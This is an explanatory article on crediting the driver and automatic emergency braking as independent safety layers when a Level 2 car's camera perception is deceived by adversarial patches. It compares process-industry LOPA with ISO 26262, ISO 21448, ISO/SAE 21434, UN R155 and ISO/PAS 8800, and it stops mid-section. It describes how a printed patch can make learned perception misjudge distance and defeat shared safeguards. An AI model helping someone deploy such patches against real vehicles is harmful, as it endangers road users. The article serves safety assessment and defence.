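# Can the driver and automatic emergency braking be credited as independent protection against adversarial attacks on a car's camera perception?

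## How protection layers are credited in process plants and in cars

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Engineers who apply the standard rarely have to make a single component perfect, because they can lower the demands on it if something else would prevent the harm, such as an attentive driver or a function that brakes automatically. The risk reduction that an analysis claims for such a safeguard is called a credit, and it can be a number or a lower required level of rigour.

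A safeguard can be credited only if it still works after the component has failed. That is often a fair assumption when the component is a worn-out chip. It is harder to defend for a camera with learned software (trained on examples instead of programmed by hand), because an attacker can deliberately alter an image or a scene so that the software errs. Researchers call such an alteration an adversarial perturbation, or a patch if it is printed or projected. Whether the driver and the automatic brakes can still be credited in that case depends on why they were credited originally. The process industry (refineries, chemical plants) has an explicit method for deciding what to credit, and car makers have a less explicit one.

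### A Level 2 car on a motorway

The running example is a car following another vehicle on a motorway with a Level 2 driver-assistance system switched on. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, and the driver must supervise at all times. The standards body SAE International defines the levels, which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car drives itself under all conditions).

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a set distance to the vehicle ahead. In this car, it gets the distance from the camera module, which consists of a forward camera and learned software that finds the vehicle and estimates the gap. Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car on a path within its lane. With both functions on, the driver no longer steers or works the pedals and only watches. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for the US road-safety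 regulator NHTSA, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) found that the lane-centring systems then on sale relied mainly on cameras. Forward collision warning (FCW) alerts the driver when a collision ahead is likely, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes by itself when it calculates that a collision is imminent. The driver can also brake at any moment.

As an illustration, suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, and its ACC should keep a gap of 45 metres. A patch on the back of the vehicle ahead makes the camera module report every gap as 50% longer than it is. ACC then settles at a true distance of 30 metres, which is one second behind instead of one and a half. The vehicle ahead brakes, and the gap shrinks to 20 metres with a closing speed of 10 metres a second. Time to collision (TTC), a common measure of the danger, is the gap divided by the closing speed,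 so the true TTC is two seconds. A function that combines the camera's figure of 30 metres with the correct closing speed calculates a TTC of three seconds and reacts later than it should. Whether FCW and AEB use the camera's figure depends on the design of the car.

### Layer of protection analysis

The process industry credits safeguards through layer of protection analysis (LOPA). An analyst takes one accident sequence and estimates how often its initiating event occurs, then multiplies that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the safeguard fails when it is needed. The calculation may include only independent protection layers (IPLs). An IPL can stop the sequence by itself, and neither the initiating event nor the failure of another safeguard affects it.

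A course by the engineering firm Kenexis, *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) Participant Training*, works through a small case. A control loop fails once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An operator who responds to an alarm has a PFD of 0.1, and so do the check valves. The accident frequency is then

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 per year.

The target in the example is 0.0001 a year, the course's limit for severe injury. The plant's accident frequency is still ten times too high, so it needs another layer with a PFD of 0.1. Analysts also measure risk reduction in credits. Each credit is a tenfold reduction, so a layer with a PFD of 0.1 counts as one credit and a relief valve with a PFD of 0.01 counts as two.

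The multiplication is only as good as the independence behind it. If the event that upset the control loop also silences the alarm and jams the valves, both layers fail every time, and the frequency is 0.1 × 1 × 1, a hundred times the calculated figure. This is why LOPA sets conditions on what may count as a layer. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, give these:

- The layer is independent of the initiating event and of the other layers.
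- It is capable, which includes being fast enough.
- Somebody maintains it, or keeps it in practice if it is a person's task.
- Somebody has validated the PFD that the analysis uses.
- Documents and periodic audits show that all of this remains true.

These conditions are hard for a human layer to meet. The operator must detect the deviation, diagnose it, decide and act before the harm occurs, and about 20 minutes is adequate for this according to the Kenexis course. Bridges and Clark say that one way to validate the response is for each operator to practise it about once a year. If all the human factors are well controlled, they expect a PFD of about 0.05, which analysts normally round up to 0.1. Fatigue alone can multiply error rates by up to 20. The usual PFD of 0.1 for an operator's response therefore applies to a trained person with an alarm, a procedure and time to think, whereas a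 motorway driver has only seconds to react.

A second case in the Kenexis course shows how strict the independence condition can be. A control loop on a distillation column malfunctions and pressure builds up. Of the three safeguards that look relevant, the relief valve gets two credits, while the operator and an interlock in the control system get none. The slides give no reason for the zeros, but the interlock's fits one of the course's rules, which says that when a control loop's failure is the initiating event, equipment from that loop cannot justify a credit. The rule keeps the analyst from relying on a broken instrument to detect its own error.

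In the same exercise for the motorway car, the initiating event is the camera module overstating the gap, and the candidate layers are AEB and the driver. FCW is not a candidate on its own because a warning does not slow the car unless the driver brakes. The analyst also cannot count the driver twice, once for seeing the brake lights and again for hearing the warning, because the course allows only one credit for the operator. That leaves at most two layers, which would cut the risk a hundredfold if each had a PFD of 0.1. AEB that reads its distance from the deceived camera has much the same problem as the interlock on the column.

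### What ISO 26262 has in place of LOPA

ISO 26262 contains no LOPA. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) starts by defining the item, which is the vehicle function under analysis, then proceeds through a hazard analysis to a functional safety concept. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) covers the splitting of requirements, the coexistence of elements, dependent failures and safety analyses. Neither part has a clause on listing layers and multiplying their PFDs.

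Part of the reason is that cars differ from plants. ISO 26262 is adapted from IEC 61508, a general standard based on a model of equipment with protective functions around it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2012), a guideline since replaced by a 2018 edition, points out that a car does not always allow this separation, because its safety depends on the behaviour of the control systems themselves. For example, ACC and AEB use the same brakes, whereas a refinery can have a relief valve used only for protection.

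ISO 26262 nevertheless relies on other safeguards in four ways. They count toward the controllability rating in the hazard analysis, and they can also be measures outside the item, safety mechanisms inside it, or redundant elements that share a requirement.

### From severity, exposure and controllability to an ASIL

The hazard analysis rates each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Brewer and colleagues quote ISO's definition of controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved, possibly with support from external measures". These persons include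 the driver, passengers and people near the vehicle.

The three ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the lowest required rigour, to D, the highest. Below A is QM, for quality management, where ordinary good engineering is enough. For the worst severity, S3, the standard's table reads:

| Exposure | C1, simply controllable | C2, normally controllable | C3, difficult or impossible |
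|---|---|---|---|
| E1, very low | QM | QM | A |
| E2, low | QM | A | B |
| E3, medium | A | B | C |
| E4, high | B | C | D |

Adding the three class numbers reproduces the whole table (Schildbach, 2018, *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*). A sum of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM. A zero on any scale gives QM regardless of the sum.

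Suppose the analysts rate exposure to following another car on a motorway as E4 and the severity of a high-speed rear-end collision as S3. If they judge that the driver can hardly prevent the crash, the requirement not to overstate the gap to the car ahead gets ASIL D. If they judge the event normally controllable, it gets ASIL C, and if simply controllable, ASIL B. The camera module is the same in all three cases, and the rating changes only with the analysts' judgment of how well people on the road can avoid the crash.

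A Level 2 camera can end up with no ASIL for the errors that the driver is expected to catch. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes how BMW assured its first Level 3 car, gives the example of a lane-keeping system at the lower levels of automation. A driver cannot hold the car against an extreme steering torque, so an ASIL D limiter, which needs no complex perception, caps the torque. The driver will probably correct a gentler drift out of the lane, so its controllability is rated C1. That usually leads to QM, and the drift then falls outside ISO 26262.

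### One controllability class and one LOPA credit

In the table, moving one controllability class changes the ASIL by one level, except at the edges. At S3 and E1, C2 and C1 are both QM, so moving between them changes nothing. At S3 and E4, going from C1 to C0 takes the rating from ASIL B to no ASIL, skipping ASIL A.

Lowering the required integrity level by one for each controllability class resembles crediting each protection layer with a factor of ten, and both scales derive from IEC 61508. Each safety integrity level (SIL) in that standard spans a factor of ten in average PFD, from 0.01 to 0.1 for SIL 1, 0.001 to 0.01 for SIL 2, and so on to SIL 4. Both methods also let a component be less dependable if somebody or something else will probably prevent the accident. An engineer from the process industry could easily read the step from C3 to C2 as "the driver fails one time in ten".

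Under ISO 26262, an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) differs from a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) in both its inputs and its result. LOPA starts from how often the initiating event happens. The ASIL rating leaves that out, because its exposure factor describes the traffic situation, not the fault. According to ISO's 2012 guideline, a safety integrity level (SIL) is defined probabilistically, whereas an ASIL is not based on the probability of the hazard, although complying with it brings some probabilistic targets. *Risk Management Core* (2023), a paper on representing risk in automated driving, observes that ISO 26262 merges risk reduction and integrity, so one letter expresses both how much protection is necessary and how carefully it must be built.

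Even the targets for random hardware failures do not change tenfold with every ASIL level. Schildbach lists targets of 10 failures per billion hours for ASIL D and 100 for both C and B, so dropping from C to B does not relax the hardware target.

A worked example by Werling and colleagues shows the gap between the scales, though they warn that they simplified its numbers. The example assumes that a vehicle partly blocks the lane about once in 50 hours of driving, that a car that does not react always collides with it, and that one collision in ten is fatal. To stay within a budget of one death per billion hours, the system may miss the blocking vehicle with a probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷. That is stricter than SIL 4, whose band goes down only to 10⁻⁵. The ISO 26262 classes for the same event are E2, C3 and S3, which give ASIL B, the second-lowest of the four levels. A fixed conversion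 between ASILs and factors of ten could not produce both results.

A LOPA sheet lists each layer on its own line, so a reviewer can strike one out and redo the calculation. A controllability class is a single judgement about the whole event. If the analysts had both the driver and some automatic help in mind when they assigned C1, a reviewer can't tell from the class how much each contributed.

### Which safeguards the hazard analysis may count

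AEB could not improve the controllability rating under Werling and colleagues' narrow reading of the standard, which lets the rating reflect only the reactions of the driver or other people in traffic. Under this reading, other circumstances that would avert a collision belong in the description of the scenario, where they may lower the exposure class. The standard's definition of controllability is a little wider, since it allows for support from external measures (those outside the item).

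Under the usual reading of Part 3, analysts rate the item as though it had none of its own safety mechanisms, but they may take account of a measure outside the item if it is available and sufficiently independent. The item's own mechanisms are excluded because the ASIL determines how rigorously engineers must build them. Counting them beforehand would lower that standard by assuming they were already good. An assessor who has to defend crediting an external measure should check the exact wording of clause 6.4 of Part 3 and compare it with the examples of external measures in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018).

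On this reading, whether AEB can be credited depends largely on where the manufacturer draws the boundary of the item. If AEB and ACC form one item, AEB is an internal mechanism and the hazard analysis must ignore it. If AEB is a separate item, it is an external measure, and the analysts may count it once they have shown that it is independent. Redrawing the boundary does not change the wiring, so a credit that appears only after the boundary is moved deserves suspicion. In their analysis of Level 4 and 5 vehicles, Brewer and colleagues cautiously assumed no help from other vehicle systems, because no rule required a car to have them, and rated those vehicles C3.

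In the functional safety concept, engineers take into account the safeguards that the hazard analysis leaves out. They assign safety requirements to parts of the item or to external measures, using mechanisms such as fault detection, a switch to a safe state, driver warnings, and logic that arbitrates between conflicting commands. The danger at this stage is that they count the same safeguard twice. If the driver's reaction has already lowered the ASIL through the controllability rating, the same reaction to a warning is not a second safeguard, for the same reason that LOPA counts the operator only once.

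Because driverless cars have no driver to rate, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose extending controllability to the car's own fallback system. Anyone claiming a controllability class for the fallback would have to state the driving conditions, the family of faults and the time available, and report how often the fallback succeeded, with a confidence interval.

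### Decomposition, independence and common causes

ASIL decomposition is the only place where ISO 26262 explicitly accepts redundancy in exchange for less rigour. Engineers split a safety requirement into redundant requirements with lower ASILs and assign these to sufficiently independent elements. For example, an ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements. This option is important for learned components. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) reports no other known way to lower such a component's ASIL once the hazard analysis is complete.

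ASIL decomposition requires each element to satisfy the original requirement alone, which perception systems have difficulty doing. Werling and colleagues describe a design with separate radar, camera and lidar channels, in which any two can trigger the brakes. No channel detects every obstacle, so none fulfils the requirement by itself, and all three keep the original ASIL despite the redundancy. A camera and a radar that compensate for each other's weaknesses may therefore make a car much safer without qualifying for decomposition.

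The other condition is independence. Two elements are independent if no single event or root cause makes both fail and neither one's failure makes the other fail. Failures of several elements from one cause are called common-cause failures, and a failure of one element that makes another fail is called a cascading failure. ISO 26262 calls both types dependent failures and devotes a clause of Part 9 to analysing them. Anyone who claims a decomposition has to carry out that analysis, and under the 2012 guideline, the safety assessor confirms that it justifies the claim of sufficient independence.

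In the motorway example, a patch that makes the camera module send both ACC and AEB an overestimate of the gap to the vehicle ahead is a common cause. If the camera module writes a wrong distance to a shared store of object data and AEB then uses it, the failure is a cascade. Separate sensors would remove both problems, but ACC and AEB would still share the brakes. Independence is always relative to a cause, so two elements that are independent with respect to a blown fuse may still fail together under a patch attack.

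### Four ways for the gap to be wrong

The camera module can report 45 metres instead of 30 for very different reasons, and the value of a second layer varies with them.

The reason may be a random hardware fault, which comes from a physical process such as wear or environmental stress. For example, a memory cell in the image processor may fail and corrupt the distance. Engineers can estimate the rates of these faults, and two separate chips seldom wear out at the same moment, so redundancy works well here and multiplying probabilities is most defensible.

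A systematic fault comes from a mistake in the design or specification. All software faults are systematic. For example, if a developer enters the wrong focal length, every car of that model will overstate every gap. Adding a second copy of the component doesn't help, because it contains the same mistake. Having independent teams each write the program helps less than one might hope, because, as Schildbach notes, their versions are likely to contain the same errors.

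A functional insufficiency is a limit in a system's specification or performance that causes a hazard even though nothing is broken and the code has no errors. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a system must detect a pedestrian within 50 metres with an error of at most one metre, and tests will turn up violations however long the developers work on it. On the motorway, low sun behind an oddly shaped trailer might be enough to expose such a limit. ISO 26262 fits these cases badly because it defines a malfunction against the design intent. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) identifies the underlying assumption that a system which perfectly implements its intent will be safe. Conditions such as low sun and odd trailers still occur with some frequency, which a manufacturer can estimate by driving and counting.

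An adversarial perturbation also leaves every part of the car intact and works through the same kind of limit in the learned model, but here a person has searched for that limit. The attacker can try patches until one works, choose the stretch of road, and prefer a patch that deceives every function that uses the image. Schildbach puts malicious attacks under security, apart from functional safety. An attacker's choices have no natural rate, and they can make several layers fail together, which the multiplication treats as rare. A PFD that a manufacturer has measured on ordinary roads therefore gives no estimate of how often the layer fails when somebody is trying to defeat it.

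## Which standard covers a deliberately perturbed image

Analysts credit the driver or AEB on the basis of an analysis done under a standard, and each standard limits the causes its analyses consider. If that analysis leaves out adversarial patches, nobody has checked the credit against them. For the motorway car, an assessor therefore has to identify which document covers the cause (the patch on the vehicle ahead), which covers the hazard (the car follows too closely and brakes too late), and which covers the claim that the driver or AEB would still prevent the crash.

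### ISO 26262 and a camera that met its design

ISO 26262 addresses "possible hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour of safety-related E/E systems" (electrical and electronic systems). Its scope statement, which ISO repeats in Part 9, excludes "the nominal performance of E/E systems". The patch is therefore in scope only if a camera module that reports 45 metres instead of 30 has malfunctioned, which engineers can argue either way.

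Suppose the specification allows the module to misjudge the distance by more than 10% in one frame out of twenty, and tests confirm that it does better than that. Then somebody sticks a patch on the vehicle ahead, and the module misjudges the distance. Nothing in the car is broken, and the network produces the output that its training determines for that image. On this reading, the module met its design, the error concerns nominal performance, and ISO 26262 does not apply.

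The opposite reading treats the error as a systematic fault, like the wrong focal length. Somebody left patches out of the specification's requirements or the training images. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the standard for functional insufficiencies, and its introduction accepts that these could be interpreted as systematic faults. It adds that the measures against them are specific to ISO 21448, because ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe".

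An assessor may prefer the second reading because it puts the error under an ASIL, but this helps less than it seems to. Engineers deal with systematic faults through reviews, coding rules and tests against the specification, and none of these will find a harmful patch if the specification never mentions patches. Once the manufacturer adds a requirement about patches, violating it is a malfunction on either reading, so looking for that requirement is more useful than arguing about which reading is right.

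ISO 26262 already covers the hazard, because a failed memory cell can shorten the gap to the vehicle ahead just as an adversarial patch can. The hazard analysis therefore includes the event and its controllability class, but the analysts chose that class with malfunctions in mind. The 2018 edition added references to cybersecurity and more guidance on dependent failures, but its scope statement still covers only malfunctioning behaviour.

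### The third edition of ISO 26262

Work on a new edition is under way but has not changed this so far. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the testing company UL expected publication in 2027, with updates for artificial intelligence. The parts are progressing at different speeds. Work on Part 3, which contains the hazard analysis, began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. Part 3's title changes from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". The vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, was a second working draft in March 2026.

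Part 8, on supporting processes, is further along. National standards bodies began a twelve-week ballot on the draft on 14 October 2026, so voting should end in early January 2027. The scope in ISO's draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* still excludes nominal performance. The parts share most of their scope text, so the others will probably keep the exclusion. For now, assessors have to work with the 2018 edition.

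### ISO 21448 and the weakness without the attacker

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which it defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns such an insufficiency into a hazard, such as low sun behind an oddly shaped trailer. The standard applies to automation levels 1 to 5 and to emergency intervention systems, so it covers both adaptive cruise control (ACC) and automatic emergency braking (AEB) in the motorway car. Its introduction lists a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input as one cause of hazardous behaviour, and describes it as particularly relevant to machine learning.

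A patch looks like a textbook triggering condition, but the official scope statement from ISO excludes "cybersecurity threats". An overview table in the standard, which assigns causes of hazards to documents, does not settle the matter because the patch fits three of its rows:

- Insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms belong to ISO 21448.
- Effects of the vehicle's surroundings, including other road users, belong to ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and several other standards.
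- Attacks that exploit vehicle security vulnerabilities belong to ISO/SAE 21434.

If an advertisement on a lorry's rear doors happens to make the camera module overestimate the gap, that is an ordinary safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) problem. If an attacker copies the advertisement onto another lorry, the trigger becomes a cybersecurity threat, even though the camera receives the same image and the network has the same weakness. It is therefore sensible for ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, to cover the weakness in both cases, and for a security standard to cover the chance that someone will exploit it.

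This division can leave exploitable weaknesses in the car. Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer sets acceptance criteria for the residual risk and then evaluates known and unknown scenarios against them. A pattern that occurs by chance once in a billion kilometres could easily meet those criteria. The manufacturer would be right to accept the risk of a chance encounter, but an attacker could then use the same weakness as often as they like.

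ISO 21448 is also relevant to whether the driver can be credited as protection. It uses inattention at Level 2 as one example of why users must understand a system and its limits, and it covers interface designs that make drivers inattentive. On that basis, an assessor can question the driver's controllability class in normal traffic, but not yet under attack. ISO published the standard in June 2022 and has since marked it for revision.

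### ISO/SAE 21434 and a sticker on another car

The security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (August 2021), sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, "including their components and interfaces". Its central method is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), in which analysts work out what an attacker could do, how much harm would follow and how feasible the attack is. The standard prescribes no particular technology.

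The standard's definitions fit each step of the motorway attack. An attack path is a set of deliberate actions, such as sticking a patch on a car. The patch compromises a property of something valuable, in this case the integrity of the reported distance. The rear-end collision is the damage scenario, which the standard defines as an adverse consequence for a road user. A weakness is any "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour", so the network can have a weakness without containing an error. None of these definitions requires the attacker to connect to the car or send it a message.

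An assessor can reasonably insist that the patch appear in the TARA, although a manufacturer could cite two passages of the standard to leave it out. The first gives examples of weaknesses: missing requirements, design flaws, hardware and software defects, poor procedures and outdated functions. The limited accuracy of a trained model is not among them, but the examples do not limit the definition. The second puts systems external to the vehicle, such as servers, out of scope, although analysts may consider them. The manufacturer therefore does not have to secure other cars' bumpers, but the item under analysis is the following car's own camera module, so the effect of a patched bumper on that camera is still in scope.

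The ISO/SAE standard creates a further problem for anyone claiming a credit because it describes the work from the perspective of a single item. If ACC and AEB are separate items, one team may analyse a patch against ACC and another may analyse it against AEB, without either asking what happens when the same patch deceives both. The standard allows analysts to consider the whole vehicle's architecture, or the set of cybersecurity cases for its items, but does not require it. It also recommends no fixed number of defences. Its passage on defence in depth says that another layer can help contain an attack that has passed the first, but it gives that layer no numerical credit and does not require it to be independent.

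ISO lists ISO/SAE 21434 as complementary to ISO 26262 and not legally mandatory, though regulatory pressure is making it a de facto requirement. A second edition will not soon settle whether the standard covers stickers. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (Krzeszewski, 2025), a co-convener of the working group reports that the scope will not change and will still exclude external systems. The group plans to clarify how those systems relate to the vehicle, but it expects development to start in 2026 and take at least three years.

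Two companion documents were closer to completion. According to HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), the working group expected both in the first quarter of 2026. PAS 8475 introduces targeted attack feasibility and cybersecurity assurance levels, which scale the rigour of security engineering much as ASILs do for safety engineering. TR 8477 covers verification and validation, and Krzeszewski expects the second edition to incorporate it.

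### UN Regulation 155

Manufacturers can choose whether to follow an ISO standard, but they need type approval to sell cars in countries that apply UN Regulation 155. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), includes all amendments up to Supplement 3, which took effect on 10 January 2025. It covers passenger cars and most other road vehicles with at least one electronic control unit. It defines cyber security as protection "from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components".

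The regulation defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person. It does not define "cyber threat", and one could argue that a piece of printed vinyl is not one. However, a manufacturer must consider the threats listed in Annex 5 "and other relevant threats", so it cannot exclude the patch just because Annex 5 does not list it. Approval authorities must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not done an exhaustive risk assessment or has not protected the vehicle type against the risks it identified. They also test a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the assessment rated high.

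The manufacturer's own risk rating therefore matters. If its analysts rate the patch as low risk because "the driver will brake", the authority has less reason to test the attack, and the security assessment includes a credit for the driver that no one has checked there. The regulation has no rule for crediting the driver in this way.

Recent work on amendments has dealt with other problems. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle regulations, lists proposals from April and May 2026 on converted vehicles and separately approved components. A British proposal would extend the threat table to attacks that reach an automated vehicle through the company operating it, such as spoofed messages, code injection and denial of service.

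### A safety requirement for a learned detector

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, adds rules for components that use artificial intelligence. ISO published it in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, a type of document it can issue faster than a full standard, and has already marked it for revision. It addresses undesired vehicle behaviour "due to output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements". A wrong distance from the camera module is an output insufficiency, so the weakness the patch exploits is in scope. The scope statement does not mention attackers. The specification has a section on the role of quantitative targets in a safety argument, and the choice of target determines whether a patch can affect that argument.

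Hawkins (2025) works through an example of such a target for the British Standards Institution (BSI) in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. The example follows a camera-based stop-sign detector from the vehicle's safety analysis to the tests. The analysis first sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing that limit by the number of signs the car is likely to meet over that distance gives the permissible probability of missing any single sign. For example, if the limit were one miss and the car met 100 signs, the probability would be 1%.

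The detector sees each sign in many frames, so missing one frame is not the same as missing the sign. Engineers use the frame rate and the decision logic to work out how many detections the car needs, and the top speed and worst-case braking to work out how early it needs them. For the detector in the case, this leads to three requirements:

- It correctly detects a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
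- Where there is no sign, it reports none with a probability above 99% per frame.
- It places a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins then translates these into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which developers can use in training and testing. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well it locates the signs. The detector must reach 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage.

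The 95% detection rate makes sense for ordinary signs. A car travelling at 10 metres a second with a camera that takes 10 frames a second gets 80 frames over the last 80 metres. At 95%, it detects the sign in 76 of them, which is plenty if the four misses are scattered. But a patch on the sign is there in every frame, so the car may miss the sign in all 80.

This barely affects the detector's score. Suppose it finds signs in 96% of ordinary frames, and an attacker hides one sign in a million. Its overall rate falls from 96% to 95.9999%, which is still above the requirement, but a car that approaches the patched sign is certain to miss it. A similar requirement for the motorway car, such as estimating the gap to within 5% in 95% of frames, would have the same defect. The module could meet it and still overstate the gap by half for as long as the car follows the patched vehicle.

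The robustness tests do not cover deliberately perturbed images. In one of them, the developers add increasing amounts of artificial haze, and the selected model keeps its precision of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. That is useful evidence about fog, but an attacker can make changes that look nothing like haze. The tested ranges for obscuration include 10% of the sign, so a patch covering a tenth of it would fall within the tested percentage, but its pattern, chosen to deceive the network, could still be unlike anything in the test images. A requirement for deliberately perturbed images would have to cover, for example, every patch up to a given size, and no average over a test set can show that a detector meets it.

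Hawkins applies only some of the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800 and deals only with functional insufficiencies, so the case doesn't show that the specification ignores attacks. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, consider ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning in cars. They report that it directly addresses a lack of robustness and recommends measures including redundancy and robustness testing.

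### Documents for other kinds of vehicle and system

ISO/TS 5083 comes closest to combining safety and security in one document, but it is aimed at higher levels of automation than the motorway car has. Simkin's slides, *AI and Functional Safety* (2023), describe it as guidance for developing and validating Level 3 and 4 automated driving systems. It outlines cybersecurity considerations at every step, and one annex covers the safety and cybersecurity of AI. It was still a draft at the time, expected to be published by the end of 2023. A manufacturer could use its methods for a Level 2 car, but not its assumptions about who is driving.

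ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is a technical report on functional safety and AI in all industries. According to Simkin, it covers several arrangements, including one in which a safety function without AI protects equipment controlled by AI. A conventional radar-based AEB protecting against errors by a learned ACC would be an example, so the report is relevant to whether AEB can be credited as independent protection. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements. The committee planned to continue the work as a technical specification.

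Of these documents, Pavlitska and colleagues describe only UL 4600 as explicitly naming adversarial vulnerabilities. It also requires rigorous justification of safety claims, which an assessor would want for a claim about AEB. However, its full title refers to the evaluation of autonomous products, and a car that needs constant supervision is not autonomous. Pavlitska and colleagues cite the 2022 edition.

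### What two papers from 2026 find missing

Safety work can omit a component entirely if it has no ASIL. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm, 2026) disputes the common belief that a perception component rated QM cannot be dangerous. Its example is a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception software mistakes a road beside a motorway for the motorway and offers the function, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

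Their ISO 26262 analysis rates the event S2, E2 and C2, which results in QM, so no ASIL applies. The stated reason is that the driver is responsible for activating the function safely. The driver thus appears both in the controllability class and in the explanation of why the event is not relevant to safety. Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer must still assess the residual risk, even with the driver credited, because S2 and C2 are both above zero.

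The motorway car's camera module may well be QM for the same reason. But the paper does not consider attacks. Abbaspour and colleagues derive a robustness requirement that limits the loss of accuracy to below 1% under positioning errors of five metres, moderate camera noise, and light to moderate bad weather. Like the stop-sign requirements, it covers variation that nobody introduced deliberately.

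Pavlitska and colleagues consider an attacker and conclude that existing standards do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks, and that neither a safety analysis nor a security analysis is enough alone. They propose carrying out the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 and the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) of ISO/SAE 21434 together, starting from a shared definition of the item, and comparing the resulting safety and security goals. Their TARA includes a scenario in which a sticker on another vehicle makes the network see an empty road. They rate the impact and overall risk as high, and the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle.

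The researchers acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgment, with no incident data behind them. The ratings also assume a car at Level 3 or above. Their hazard analysis gives adversarial inputs the worst controllability class, C3, because a Level 4 car has no driver to fall back on. A Level 2 car does have one, and the assessor has to judge how much credit to give that driver. The motorway car has both a supervising driver and an attacker, whereas Abbaspour and colleagues consider only the driver and Pavlitska and colleagues only the attacker.

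### Who owns the cause, the hazard and the credit

For the motorway car, ISO/SAE 21434 most naturally covers the attack, while ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 cover the weakness it exploits. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both cover the hazard. Only ISO 26262 has detailed rules for lowering the required integrity level when another safeguard is present, but the adversarial patch fits its scope least well.

The choice between the two readings of "malfunction" matters most for dependent failure analysis. If a deceived camera module is considered to be performing nominally, it has not failed, so a patch that deceives ACC and AEB together is not a dependent failure. The analysis can then be complete and correct yet omit the one event that defeats both layers. ISO/SAE notes that coordination with other disciplines can support the analysis of specific risks, but this remark does not make anyone responsible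 for rechecking a controllability class. An assessor should ask for the patch scenario from the TARA to be an explicit input to the dependent failure analysis, and for a named person to decide whether each credit still holds in that scenario.

| Document | Cause: the patch | Hazard: the short gap | Credit: driver and AEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Only if the wrong distance counts as a systematic fault | Yes, as the result of a malfunction | Yes, through controllability, external measures and decomposition |
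| ISO 21448 | The weakness, not the attack | Yes | Partly; it examines driver inattention and the limits of AEB |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Yes, on the natural reading | As a damage scenario | Allows layered defences, without a numerical credit |
| UN Regulation 155 | As an "other relevant threat" | As harm from a threat | No rule |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The weakness; its scope statement does not mention attacks | As undesired vehicle behaviour | Not in its scope statement |
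| ISO/TS 5083 | Includes cybersecurity, for Levels 3 and 4 | For Levels 3 and 4 | Not written for a supervising driver |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | General properties of AI | Not specific to cars | Describes non-AI safety functions around AI |
| UL 4600 | Names adversarial vulnerabilities | For autonomous products | Requires justification of safety claims |

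## Describing the attack as the event the layers must stop

A LOPA analyst credits each layer for stopping one specific event, such as a control loop failing with its valve closed. "An adversarial attack on the camera" is too vague to be such an event. AEB might work against a patch that disturbs the reported gap for half a second but fail against one that overstates it for ten minutes, so a single credit covering both could be wrong for one of them.

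### What the description has to state

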